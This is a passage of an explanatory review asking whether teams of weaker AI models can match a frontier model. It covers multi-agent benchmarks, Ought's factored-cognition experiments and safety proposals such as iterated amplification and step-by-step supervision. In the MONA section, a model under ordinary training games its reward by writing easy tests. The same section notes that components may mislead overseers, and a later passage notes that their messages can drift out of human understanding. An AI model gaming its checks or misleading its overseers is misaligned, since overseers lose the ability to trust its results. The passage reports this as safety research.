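A team can also appear better than a single model because it gets a second attempt at the problem. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) compared debate and self-revision with a carefully tuned chain-of-thought prompt, using 200 problems per test. On competitive programming, debate changed GLM 4.7 Flash's score from 38.5% to 37%, while having the model revise its own answer raised it to 50%. On chess puzzles, debate lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 50.5% to 46.5%. Debate slightly improved the scores of some other models.

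### Small teams against larger models

The second question needs a larger model for comparison, with the same tools. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, provided both, using the open Qwen3 models. Their team has an orchestrator and three helpers, which search the web, run code and read files. The main comparison is between a team of models with 8 billion parameters and a single agent with 32 billion that uses the tools directly. In these results, the orchestrator and the single agents wrote a chain of thought, but the helpers didn't:

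| Test | 8B, one agent | 8B, team | 32B, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research tasks with tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue (questions with several hops) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The small team was ahead on one test, level on one and behind on three, mostly by small margins. The abstract of the conference version says small teams consistently outperform much larger single agents, which overstates these results. The lead in mathematics is also uncertain, because the scores suggest 60 attempts at AIME problems, in which case the team got six more right than the 32B agent.

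On GAIA, most of the improvement came from the tools. The 8B model scored 8.5% without them and 21.8% with them, and dividing the work among agents added only another 1.2 points. The first version of the study reported that a 4B model could outperform a 32B model on GAIA, but only the smaller model had tools. Adding tools doubled the 32B model's score from 11.5% to 23%. But on mathematics and science, the team clearly did better than the 8B model with the same tools.

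The small team was also faster than the single agents. It took 7.9 seconds per question without a chain of thought, and giving the orchestrator one added only 0.6 seconds. The 32B agent took 32.9 seconds on the same two chips. Model size explains only part of this difference, since a single 8B agent took 21.8 seconds. The orchestrator worked from a short summary of progress, while the single agents reread the entire conversation at every step. A single agent could keep a summary too, so the experiment doesn't show how much time dividing the work saved.

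These results show that a team can sometimes make up for a fourfold difference in model size. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because Qwen3 32B was well below the frontier.

*Rethinking Scale* (Wang and Brorsson, 2026) tested more small models but no large one. It ran 27 open models, nearly all under 10 billion parameters, on financial tasks from 20 datasets. Each model answered directly, worked as a single agent with a calculator and two kinds of search, or worked as a team of a supervisor and three specialists, none of which had all three tools.

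On Wang and Brorsson's index of improvement over direct answers, the single agent scored 4.85 and the team 0.36. The team used 14,618 tokens per task, compared with 8,040 for the single agent and 2,356 for a direct answer. Only 72% of the team's runs ended with a usable response, compared with 80% for the single agent and nearly all of the direct answers. Agents often failed to hand over a task or got stuck trying. Teams did best on predicting bankruptcies, though often by a small margin. The five-turn limit on each run may have hurt teams in particular.

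Small models can also work together without exchanging messages. In *SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025), each model answers the same question several times. A program then takes the answer from whichever model gave the most consistent answers, and breaks ties in favour of the model that did better on earlier test questions. This method works best with models that are good at different things, such as algebra and geometry. Like voting, it fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

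Two small models combined in this way outperformed Qwen 2.5 72B on graduate-level science and school mathematics, and matched it on harder mathematics. Neither the small models nor the 72B model had tools. Combining small models saves less computation than their sizes would imply, because each model answers several times. Wang and colleagues give a pair with 24 billion and 7 billion parameters as an example of complementary strengths. Three answers from each of these models would take about 30% more computation than one answer of the same length from the 72B model, though the pair could still run on smaller machines.

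When Wang and colleagues had a group of small models discuss their answers, using three different methods, accuracy fell by up to 5.5% compared with the group's best member. The same methods improved a group of much stronger models by up to 2%. The small models tended to adopt each other's mistakes, which accounted for about 60% of the failures that Wang and colleagues analysed.

The gap between small and large models may be wider on harder tasks. *MECoBench* (2026) tests agents that act in simulated physical environments. Overall, three 8-billion-parameter agents performed nearly as well as a single 32-billion-parameter agent. On tasks with seven target objects, though, collaboration raised the small model's success rate only from 7.7% to 15.4%, while the larger model reached 38.5% alone and 75% with collaboration. Adding a fourth small agent made the results worse.

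On the same benchmark, messages helped much more when one agent depended on another. Two agents using Gemma 4 31B completed 83% of parallel tasks with messages and 72% without them. On sequential tasks, the figures were 82% and 18%.

### Which members need to be strong

A frontier model might still be partly replaceable if only one member of the team has to be strong. In the GAIA experiment, the helpers could be very weak. With an 8B orchestrator that wrote a chain of thought, the team scored 23% with 1.7B helpers and 23.6% with 32B helpers. Żywot and colleagues conclude that planning limits such teams more than execution does.

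Other experiments don't support this as a general rule. Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research. A centralized team of only GPT-5s scored 34%. Replacing the workers with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, lowered this to 19%, and replacing the orchestrator instead lowered it to 21%. Weak models weren't the only cause of low scores, since GPT-5 workers under a Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator scored 17%. In teams that debated, one GPT-5 and two GPT-5 nanos scored 51%, about the same as three GPT-5s, probably because GPT-5 made up for the weaker two.

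*ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced Gaia2, has a similar experiment with a main agent and a set of agents that operate individual apps. When all of them used Llama 4 Maverick, the team succeeded 8.5% of the time. Using the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet in one of the two roles raised this to 16% or 18%, depending on the role, but the team needed it in both to reach 29%.

The difference may depend on how much the orchestrator leaves for the workers to do. A worker can easily run a search that the orchestrator has already specified, but it is harder to work out what to search for or which of several conflicting pages to trust. This would also explain the earlier result from *Select-Then-Decompose*, in which a larger worker helped more than a larger decomposer.

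Coordinating other models well seems to require a strong model. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. GPT-5.4 did best on six, while a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was noticeably weaker at delegating work and combining results.

Weaker models can do most of the work on some tasks when a strong model directs them. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), an adviser directs workers on long research and programming tasks, and accounts for about 1% to 2% of the total model cost. With GPT-5.5 as the adviser and a budget of $100, workers using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 20.9 on rewriting Git in another programming language, while GPT-5.5 workers scored 19.7. The cheaper workers could presumably make more attempts for the same money. The GPT-5.5 workers did better on a second task, making a piece of code run faster.

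### Pools of models against the frontier

Several systems from 2026 combine different companies' models and score higher than any of those models alone. Whether this counts as replacing a frontier model depends on which models they use.

*SciOrch* (2026) trained an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters to divide science questions that include images among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system averaged 55.2% over five runs, compared with 52.9% for the best single model. The orchestrator did much worse than any of the three when it answered alone. It had learned to use the strengths of frontier models, so the result is not evidence that the system would work without them.

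The possible gain from choosing well among models is much larger. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler and colleagues, 2026) compares the best single model with an ideal router, which sends each question to a model that will answer it correctly, if there is one. From this comparison, it argues that benchmarks substantially underestimate what models can do collectively. But nobody has such a router, since building one would require knowing in advance which model will be right. In the *SciOrch* experiments, a trained router that chose one model per question scored more than ten points below the best single model.

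A better-known claim about cheap models comes from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models from many developers. It reported that panels of budget models can surpass frontier models on DRACO, a test of long research tasks. Each model on a panel answers the question, and another model combines their answers. These are some of OpenRouter's scores, as given in vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026):

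| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 43.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
| All three, combined by Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Two copies of Opus 4.8, combined by Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, combined by Opus 4.8 | 69.0% |

The budget panel came within a point of Fable 5, one of the strongest models at the time. However, Opus 4.8, itself a frontier model, wrote the panel's final answers. The list has no score for Opus 4.8 alone, so we can't tell how much the three cheaper models added. OpenRouter also has a commercial interest in the result.

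A pool with no frontier models is a better test. *Maestro* (2026) describes a pool of small open models, mostly with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Some specialise in areas such as medicine or reading charts. An orchestrator trained with reinforcement learning decides which models to use. The paper reports that the system matches or exceeds GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This is the most favourable result here for replacing a frontier model, at least on tasks that suit the specialists. But the developers ran the evaluation themselves, and both models they compared their system with date from 2025. They also state that the whole pool is much smaller than GPT-5, although OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size. None of these comparisons includes a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

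### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The most impressive result from a large team so far is a mathematical proof that OpenAI published in September 2026. It shows that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that the company put thousands of agents on the question. Other reports give the number as about 10,000 and the time as 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, that is about 100 years of work for one agent.

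None of the agents was a weak model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the system used an internal model. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing it as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, which the company had recently released. The article puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars, which would be at least about a dollar per agent per hour.

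The proof therefore shows that many copies of a very strong model can work on one hard problem at the same time and succeed. It is less clear how much they divided the work. Ten thousand agents could each take on a different lemma, or most of them could try the whole problem in different ways until one found a promising approach. These would be very different evidence about splitting a capability, and the number of agents alone doesn't show which happened.

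The source of the main idea is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge allege that their own unpublished research, which had gone into OpenAI's coding tool Codex, may have influenced the work. If they are right, the agents may have started with more of the solution than it appeared.

MAKER used a small model for every step of its million-move puzzle, but people had supplied the plan. The Navier–Stokes agents had to find much of their own plan, and they used one of the strongest models to do it. Running that system on a weaker model, with the same tools and a similar budget, would directly test whether weaker models suffice.

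## Experiments with people who each see a small part of a problem

Before language models could do research or write reliable code, researchers used human participants to test whether thinking could be divided among workers. Much of this work came from Ought, a non-profit that studied factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small, mostly independent parts, each done by a worker who sees little of the whole.

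Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand out tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes too. If each of those copies can call on 100 more, the tree contains 10,101 workers and does about 2,500 hours of thinking, more than most people work in a year, although no worker thinks for longer than 15 minutes. The hypothesis is that a large enough tree could do nearly anything that one person could do with far more time.

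In the experiments, a person with ten minutes and little context stood in for a weak model. The experiments limited only the participants' time and information, not their education or skill. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* made the general case for safety research with people, particularly on tasks that machine learning couldn't yet do.

A tree of such workers can run any computer program, because people can follow its instructions one at a time. Derek Elkins at Ought demonstrated this with software that records people's steps and reuses them. Ought (2018) reported that after people evaluated two short expressions in a tiny programming language, the software could evaluate every other expression by itself. As with a network cut into gates, the work can always be split if someone supplies the program. Ought wanted to know whether people working in short bursts could come up with the program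 themselves.

### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and code. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in an editor. Then a new player, who hadn't seen any of the work, took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer.

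About 100 people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems, over about 47 hours of work, and solved four of them. The organisers thought one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The average problem got seven attempts, or 70 minutes, and fifteen got fewer than five attempts, so many relays stopped before a single person would necessarily have finished. Ought didn't have anyone solve the same problems alone under controlled conditions, and the organisers concluded only that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient.

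One player described opening ten-page documents that took the entire ten minutes to read and included no next step. They made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest relay, 41 players worked on one problem, and a one-line bug remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. Skill also varied a great deal, and some players couldn't have solved these problems alone, so it is hard to attribute the failures to the relay.

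The share of a turn lost to catching up depends heavily on the turn's length. If a turn lasts T minutes and a player needs c minutes to understand the earlier work, (T − c)/T of the turn is left for new work. In a ten-minute turn, three minutes of reading leaves 70%, and ten minutes leaves nothing, however many players join. In a week-long turn, a whole day of reading would still leave 86%.

### Reading and judging in parts

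Ought also tried dividing questions into trees of sub-questions. In seven one-hour sessions in late 2018, groups of 7 to 10 people from OpenAI and similar organisations worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds for each sub-question. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought still expected groups to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and described factored cognition as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

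In 2019, Ought switched from dividing the work of answering a question to dividing the work of checking an answer. Together, the judges had to pick out an honest expert's answer even when a malicious expert argued for a wrong one, and each judge could read only about 650 characters. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) acknowledged that the method didn't yet work reliably. Ought had expected participants to develop good strategies once they had rules and feedback, but they didn't.

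The most detailed results come from an experiment on film reviews in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020). An expert read a review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built an argument for the claim. In the longest version, quotations from the review supported sub-claims, which in turn supported the main claim. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be right. A claim counted as true only if the judges accepted every step.

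| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims they accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 2 | 2 of 25 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 11 | 9 of 25 | 65% |
| Sub-claims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 11 | 10 of 24 | 69% |

These figures overstate the result, because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Another reasonable choice lowered accuracy for the longest arguments to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Results were not clearly better for the longest arguments than for the shorter ones, although the case for factored cognition depends on larger trees doing better. The experts, who were Ought employees, had also chosen claims that suited arguments of this length.

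The judges missed so many true claims partly because every step had to pass, so one wrongly rejected step was enough to reject the whole claim. False claims could get through when the evidence against them was scattered through the text, because the expert rebutting them could quote only 200 characters. One false claim was that a film's activists were in high school. The review called them "rich kids" and "brats", but as a whole it suggests that they are adults, and one has finished college. Readers who each check one chapter of a novel for contradictions have the same difficulty with scattered evidence. Ought suggested letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, but hadn't tried it.

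A clear success in any of these experiments would have been strong evidence, because one working split proves that people can find one. The failures are weaker evidence, since more practice or a different division of the work might have succeeded. But they count against the hope that good ways of dividing a problem emerge on their own once people have the right software. Ought's list of its work on factored cognition includes no later experiments with people. In September 2022, Ought released a library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine calls to a language model.

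### Wentworth's case against general factorization

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against safety plans that rely on dividing problems into small parts. He called his post an uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions, not his considered view. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A plan to make AI safe through divided work has to divide nearly every sub-problem it meets, so it needs a general ability to divide problems.
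2. Companies have strong reasons to divide intellectual work well, and they still do it badly.
3. Most people in those companies mean well, so AI systems that imitate well-meaning people would have the same trouble.
4. Ought's relay experiment turned out as badly as experience with companies would suggest.

He concluded that general factorization is very unlikely to work.

For the second premise, Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law. He expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to end up with a much better contract than the pair would. An engineer in the comments describes something similar in hardware projects, where the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, which someone who knew only about the laser wouldn't have thought of.

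Another commenter objected that companies with more employees generally achieve more. Wentworth replied that a hundred people also have a hundred times as many working hours as one person, and that the test is whether they can succeed when nobody does a large part of the work. He accepted that competitive markets and production lines are working factorizations. But his argument depends on only one exception, since a single necessary sub-problem that nobody can divide is enough to block the plan.

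This is a serious difficulty for a plan with many parts, because each extra part lowers the chance that all of them can be divided. But a team that gets stuck on one part may find a way around it. The team could also give that part to a stronger model, though it would then no longer have replaced the strong model with weaker ones.

The third premise is more doubtful. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that economists attribute much of the inefficiency in organisations to conflicting interests, which copies of one model might not have. Wentworth answered that people with a shared goal still have to find out how much their choices burden each other. Another commenter gave the example of housemates who trusted each other but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules, until they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house $1 per one-in-a-million chance of infection.

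Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a developer would only have to work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and could then give it to every copy of a model, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this but said that people should test such methods on humans first.

The relay adds little to Wentworth's case because both he and Shah expected poor results. Wentworth relied partly on one participant's account that the notes were mostly useless and that a single player, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in one turn. Shah predicted poor results before anyone played, including a slowdown of more than 50 times on one hard problem, but was still optimistic about teams of AI copies.

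### Yudkowsky and Christiano on many ordinary thinkers

An earlier dispute concerned whether many ordinary thinkers can together match an exceptional one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed capability amplification, in which a system becomes more capable by consulting many copies of itself. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) objected that the copies might never reach the necessary ideas.

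Yudkowsky, who also writes on AI safety, imagined a team whose members each work for one day, starting with only arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the end. He asked how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing the full table of second derivatives. The method has no simple everyday metaphor, so a member who hasn't learned calculus can't use it in a design. He even doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

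Yudkowsky saw one way for the team to succeed, which was for its members to follow simple rules that together carried out the program of a much smarter AI, without any of them understanding it. The team would then be capable, but its members couldn't tell whether it was working towards something good or bad, and their good intentions wouldn't make it safe. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word.

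Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. But he thought that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even with only a short time each. He thought the dispute was about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He also said that inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. Strong models can now do original mathematics, as the Navier–Stokes proof showed.

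Commenters on the post discussed how much the length of each turn matters. One asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. Another thought they plausibly could, because each scientist could absorb the earlier work in a day or two and then add to it, but doubted that any number of scientists with ten minutes each could do so, since none of them could hold enough of the earlier work in mind. One possible solution is to divide the knowledge as well, with each worker representing one condition that a theory must meet.

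One supporter of amplification expected that within a year or two, good demonstrations would show that people could learn to break down a task like Yudkowsky's. Two years later, the same person described progress as reasonable but much slower than hoped.

### How far people stand in for models

The relay players struggled mainly with reading, which is much less of a problem for a language model. A ten-page document might be 7,000 tokens long, less than 1% of what DeepSeek's V4 accepts. Models can therefore work from notes that a person would need an entire turn to read, though the tests with Llama showed that a model may overlook a sentence in a long text. Models also don't get tired, and a developer can give every copy the same instructions, whereas Ought found that people needed several attempts to learn how to help the next player.

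In other ways, the human teams had an advantage. Their members were educated adults who differed from one another, so one player might notice what another had missed, whereas copies of a single model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Many of Ought's participants could also solve the entire task alone if they had the time. They are therefore a reasonable stand-in for a capable model with a small context, but a poor one for a model that lacks the necessary skill.

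A team of either kind may need an idea that none of its members has. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post suggested that the team could search for the idea instead of relying on a flash of insight, with some members proposing many ideas and others checking them. If each proposal had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the team would need about 700,000 proposals to have a 50% chance of finding the idea. People would need about 115,000 hours at ten minutes per proposal. Models writing 1,000 tokens per proposal would need about 700 million tokens, somewhat fewer than MAKER used on its puzzle.

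In Yudkowsky's example, however, workers who don't know calculus can neither produce nor recognise the idea, so the team would first have to develop calculus and teach it to its members through notes. Ten minutes each is too little time for people to learn it. A weak model could read an entire textbook before every call, but it might still not understand the material well enough to use it. Experiments with people can't show whether a model would.

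## Safety proposals that build a strong system from weaker parts

Ought studied divided work because several plans for safe AI depend on it. Four of them differ in how they divide the work, who does the dividing and what they withhold from the parts:

| Proposal | How it divides the work | Who divides it | What the parts should lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | By skill | Developers, with growing help from AI | Open-ended goals |
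| Iterated amplification | By sub-question | A person, then a model that imitates that person | A view of the whole problem |
| Step-by-step supervision | By step | The designer or the system itself | Rewards for later results |
| Narrow tool AI | By skill | The people who use the tools | Autonomy, generality or high capability |

### Services in place of a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI doesn't have to be a single agent with its own goals. He expects developers to build many AI services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. One of these services develops new services. If that works well enough, the collection can handle any task people ask for, although no single service can do everything.

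Developers choose the parts, and AI gradually takes over more of the development work. A running system also has to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors, so a program can look up the services closest to a task. He points out that online shops already match customers to billions of products this way.

Drexler's services can know a great deal. His main example is translation, which requires some knowledge of sport, history, chemistry and human motives. A translation system still only translates, and its training rewards nothing else. Drexler would let services overlap in knowledge wherever that makes them better. He wants them to have no open-ended goals and, where useful, no long memory, since a digital system can finish a task without keeping anything it learned along the way.

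Drexler thinks it is misleading to start with a single all-purpose system and look for ways to divide it, because engineers build complex systems by combining components. His proposal doesn't require splitting an existing frontier model, but the combined services still have to match what such a model can do, so the evidence on teams applies to them.

The finding that best supports Drexler's proposal is that 16 specialist models slightly outperformed a single model with the same training budget. The specialists shared most of their training, but his proposal allows this because it doesn't require narrow knowledge. The evidence on matching tasks to services is less favorable. In the SciOrch experiments, a trained router did much worse than the best single model.

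Drexler also argues that most bodies of knowledge are only loosely connected, so a chemical company's chemists and accountants rarely need each other's expertise. That is plausible for running a company, but less so for problems like the faulty laser that engineers fixed by changing an algorithm.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks too large for one person to do or judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Its method has a step called amplification, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines as a human answering a question with access to a model. The person breaks the question into sub-questions, such as what each design would cost and whom it would serve badly, asks several copies of the model to answer them, and combines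 the answers.

The model then trains to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together. At first it answers at random, so the person does all the work and the model learns to answer only simple questions. The person can then use its answers to help answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns next, and so on. A second model learns to imitate how the person divides questions, so the person doesn't have to take part every time.

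Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial tasks. In one, the model received a shuffle of 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after the shuffle was repeated many times. To find its position after 13 shuffles, the decomposer asks where the item is after six, then where an item in that position would be after six more, and applies the shuffle once more. The model learned these tasks almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

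A hand-written program divided all five tasks, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

The end product is a single model, which doesn't keep the tree of sub-questions and may learn to solve problems in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important because dividing a problem can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. The team of model copies therefore only has to do somewhat better than one copy of the current model, rather than match a frontier model with a reasonable amount of compute. Christiano and colleagues suggest that even a 10% improvement would provide a useful training signal. The safety benefit has to come from how people guided the training, since the finished model may be as hard to understand as any other.

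The theory of serial computation supports this proposal most. The copies can work one after another, and a long enough chain of calls can in principle do any task that a computer can do in polynomial time. But errors can build up from one level to the next, as they did when models merged parities in a tree.

Ought's experiments are the most damaging evidence, because the method depends on a person dividing the questions and Ought's participants didn't find reliable ways to do that. *AGISF Week 4*, notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, describes a possible "universality threshold", a level of ability above which enough copies of a worker could eventually do anything. The notes express doubt that ordinary human ability is above it, citing a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large group of amateurs who had help from grandmasters.

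That match is weak evidence, since the amateurs voted on their moves, and voting can't add a skill that most voters lack. A group that divided up the analysis might have done better. The notes also suggest that no amount of written reasoning would let GPT-2, an early language model, match its successor GPT-3. This is a better comparison for teams of models, because extra steps help only if the model can do each one.

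### Supervising steps instead of outcomes

Ought (2022) proposes judging an AI system by how it works, without rewarding it for its final results. To answer a research question, for example, one network could write search queries, another could pick out relevant passages, and a third could summarise them. Each would learn from human examples or feedback on its own task. The usual alternative is to train the whole system on whether people like the final answer, which encourages it to produce answers that only look good.

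Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to a single model in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning normally favours the action at step i that leads to the largest total of present and future rewards,

r_i + γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + …,

where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. MONA favours the action with the largest value of

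r_i + a_i,

where a_i is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In one MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 1 point, and a program that passes them earns another. If the model's programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and easy tests every time, ordinary training with γ = 1 favours easy tests by 2 points to 1.6. MONA leaves out the later point when rewarding the tests, so an overseer's preference for thorough tests can decide which kind the model learns to write.

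In the experiment, a model given ordinary training wrote easy tests and earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to lower rewards but much better programs. Lower rewards under step-by-step supervision can therefore look like a loss of capability when the system has improved.

Ought's version divides the work among components, while MONA divides only the training signal and leaves the model whole. In both, the component or model should have no reason to prepare for a later step in ways its overseer wouldn't approve of. It can still try to mislead the overseer within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with other methods.

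The theorem by Wies, Levine and Shashua supports this approach more than any other result, because it shows that supplying correct intermediate results can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. The approach has the most difficulty with good ideas that overseers don't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for future systems far more capable than people. In January 2025, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they considered the dangers still limited.

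### Narrow tools directed by people

Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues against building systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. It would allow "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties, such as a superhuman Go program or a general assistant of modest ability. Engineers could combine such tools with ordinary software into a system that is both general and capable, although no AI component would come close to being both on its own.

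People would make the important decisions, so they would do most of the dividing of the work. A biologist, for example, would choose the research question, then use one tool to predict how molecules behave and another to search the literature. The proposal accepts that this would slow medical progress, which it calls "a real cost".

Superhuman systems for games and some scientific predictions are the best evidence for narrow tools. The best evidence against relying on narrow tools for everything is that networks in one artificial task learned a narrow skill only when they also trained on simpler related skills. A developer could train a broad model first and then narrow it down, but if the required breadth and ability were high enough, the broad model would be the kind that the proposal is meant to avoid.

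Michaud and colleagues point out that the best AI system in a given field now tends to be a general one. One possible reason they give is that a general model is a large collection of separate skills. If so, developers could in principle copy the skills they need into a smaller model. Another possibility is that its abilities come from one general method, which could make an equally strong narrow model hard to build. Their experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and the answer may differ between skills.

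### Whether the strong model has only moved

All four proposals need someone or something to divide the work well. If that takes as much ability as a frontier model has, they still need a strong model to do it, even if weak models do the rest.

Christiano and colleagues argue that dividing a task is easier than doing it alone, but their argument shows only that it is no harder, since anyone who can do a task alone can also "divide" it by asking no sub-questions and giving the answer. Their experiments suggest that dividing is much easier for some tasks, though the rule for dividing the shuffle problem fits on one line.

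The usual reply is that the decomposer's job can also be divided. Ought describes task decomposition as just another sub-task, and Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated model to take over finding useful sub-questions. A weak model that can't divide a problem could therefore ask what kind of problem it is, which similar problems people have solved, and which of several proposed divisions looks best. Other calls could answer those questions or divide them further.

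This works only if the process reaches questions the weak model can answer. In Yudkowsky's example, a team that doesn't know calculus would have trouble breaking the invention of a calculus-based method into smaller tasks, and the same trouble breaking down the question of how to do so. MAKER's small model did break down multiplication problems successfully, but it could use methods from school textbooks.

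Tests of language-model teams give some support to both sides. Strong models coordinated teams better than weak ones, but one system used its strong adviser only sparingly. Limiting the strong model's role in this way could help with safety because people would have less of its output to check, but the model could still influence everything the others do.

A direct test would use problems that frontier models can solve and weaker ones can't, with solutions that appeared only after the weaker model's training. One team would use the weaker model for every call, including those that propose, choose and combine ways to divide each problem. A second team would use a frontier model to divide the problems and the same weaker model for everything else. Both teams would have the same tools and budget, with no plan from a person.

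The researchers would then let the first team use more and more levels of calls to decide how to divide each problem. If its score rose to match the second team's, that would be good evidence that weak models can do the dividing. If its score levelled off well below, the dividing would probably still require frontier ability. If both teams failed, that would suggest that the weak model can't do the remaining work either. None of the experiments with mixed teams of strong and weak models tested this, because they changed which model did the coordinating without letting the weaker one break the coordinating into smaller parts.

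### The dilemma of the lossless split

Even a successful split may not make AI safer. The argument runs as follows:

1. A team that replaces a frontier model without loss can do everything the model can.
2. Some of the things a frontier model can do are dangerous.
3. The team as a whole can therefore do those dangerous things too.
4. A team that replaces the model with some loss is less capable, slower or more expensive.
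5. Developers and customers will usually prefer the undivided model if it is available.
6. A split therefore either keeps the danger or loses out to undivided systems.

The third step follows from the first two, but having the same abilities doesn't make two systems equally dangerous. A team has boundaries where people can limit what each part receives. Drexler notes that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. For example, a service that designs factory equipment could work without access to customer records or to a service that designs toxins. The parts together might still be able to do something dangerous, but only if someone connected them in the necessary way.

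Developers could also try to remove only the dangerous abilities by leaving out the services that provide them. This is harder if the parts overlap. When researchers dropped nine of the 16 specialist language models, the remaining seven did almost as well as the full set, partly because they had learned much of the same material in their shared training. This overlap is good for reliability, but it also suggests that removing one specialist may not remove the team's knowledge of its subject.

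Another possible advantage is that people may be able to follow the instructions and results that the parts exchange, and so notice a dangerous plan that would stay hidden inside one large model. A team could then be safer without being less capable. This depends on the messages meaning what they appear to mean, and competition makes that harder to maintain. Ought expects that training all the parts together to improve the final result will almost always raise the score on any single measure. As the parts adjust to each other, people can no longer make sense of their individual roles. Computer vision and language processing both moved from separate, designed stages to networks trained as a whole, which worked much better.

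The fifth step is less convincing for tasks with slow or unreliable feedback. Developers can't easily train a model on the results of a 30-year forecast, so an undivided system may have no advantage there. When the only feedback is a flawed reward, the apparent advantage may also be false, as it was in the programming experiment with MONA. Ought adds that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would probably accept step-by-step supervision for the most important uses, provided someone had already worked out how to make it good enough.

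For most other tasks, the fifth step seems right unless rules limit undivided systems. Keep The Future Human proposes such limits, including caps on computing power. Tool AI then only has to be good enough for people to accept the caps, which is much easier than matching the best model anyone could build.

### Why safe parts may not make a safe whole

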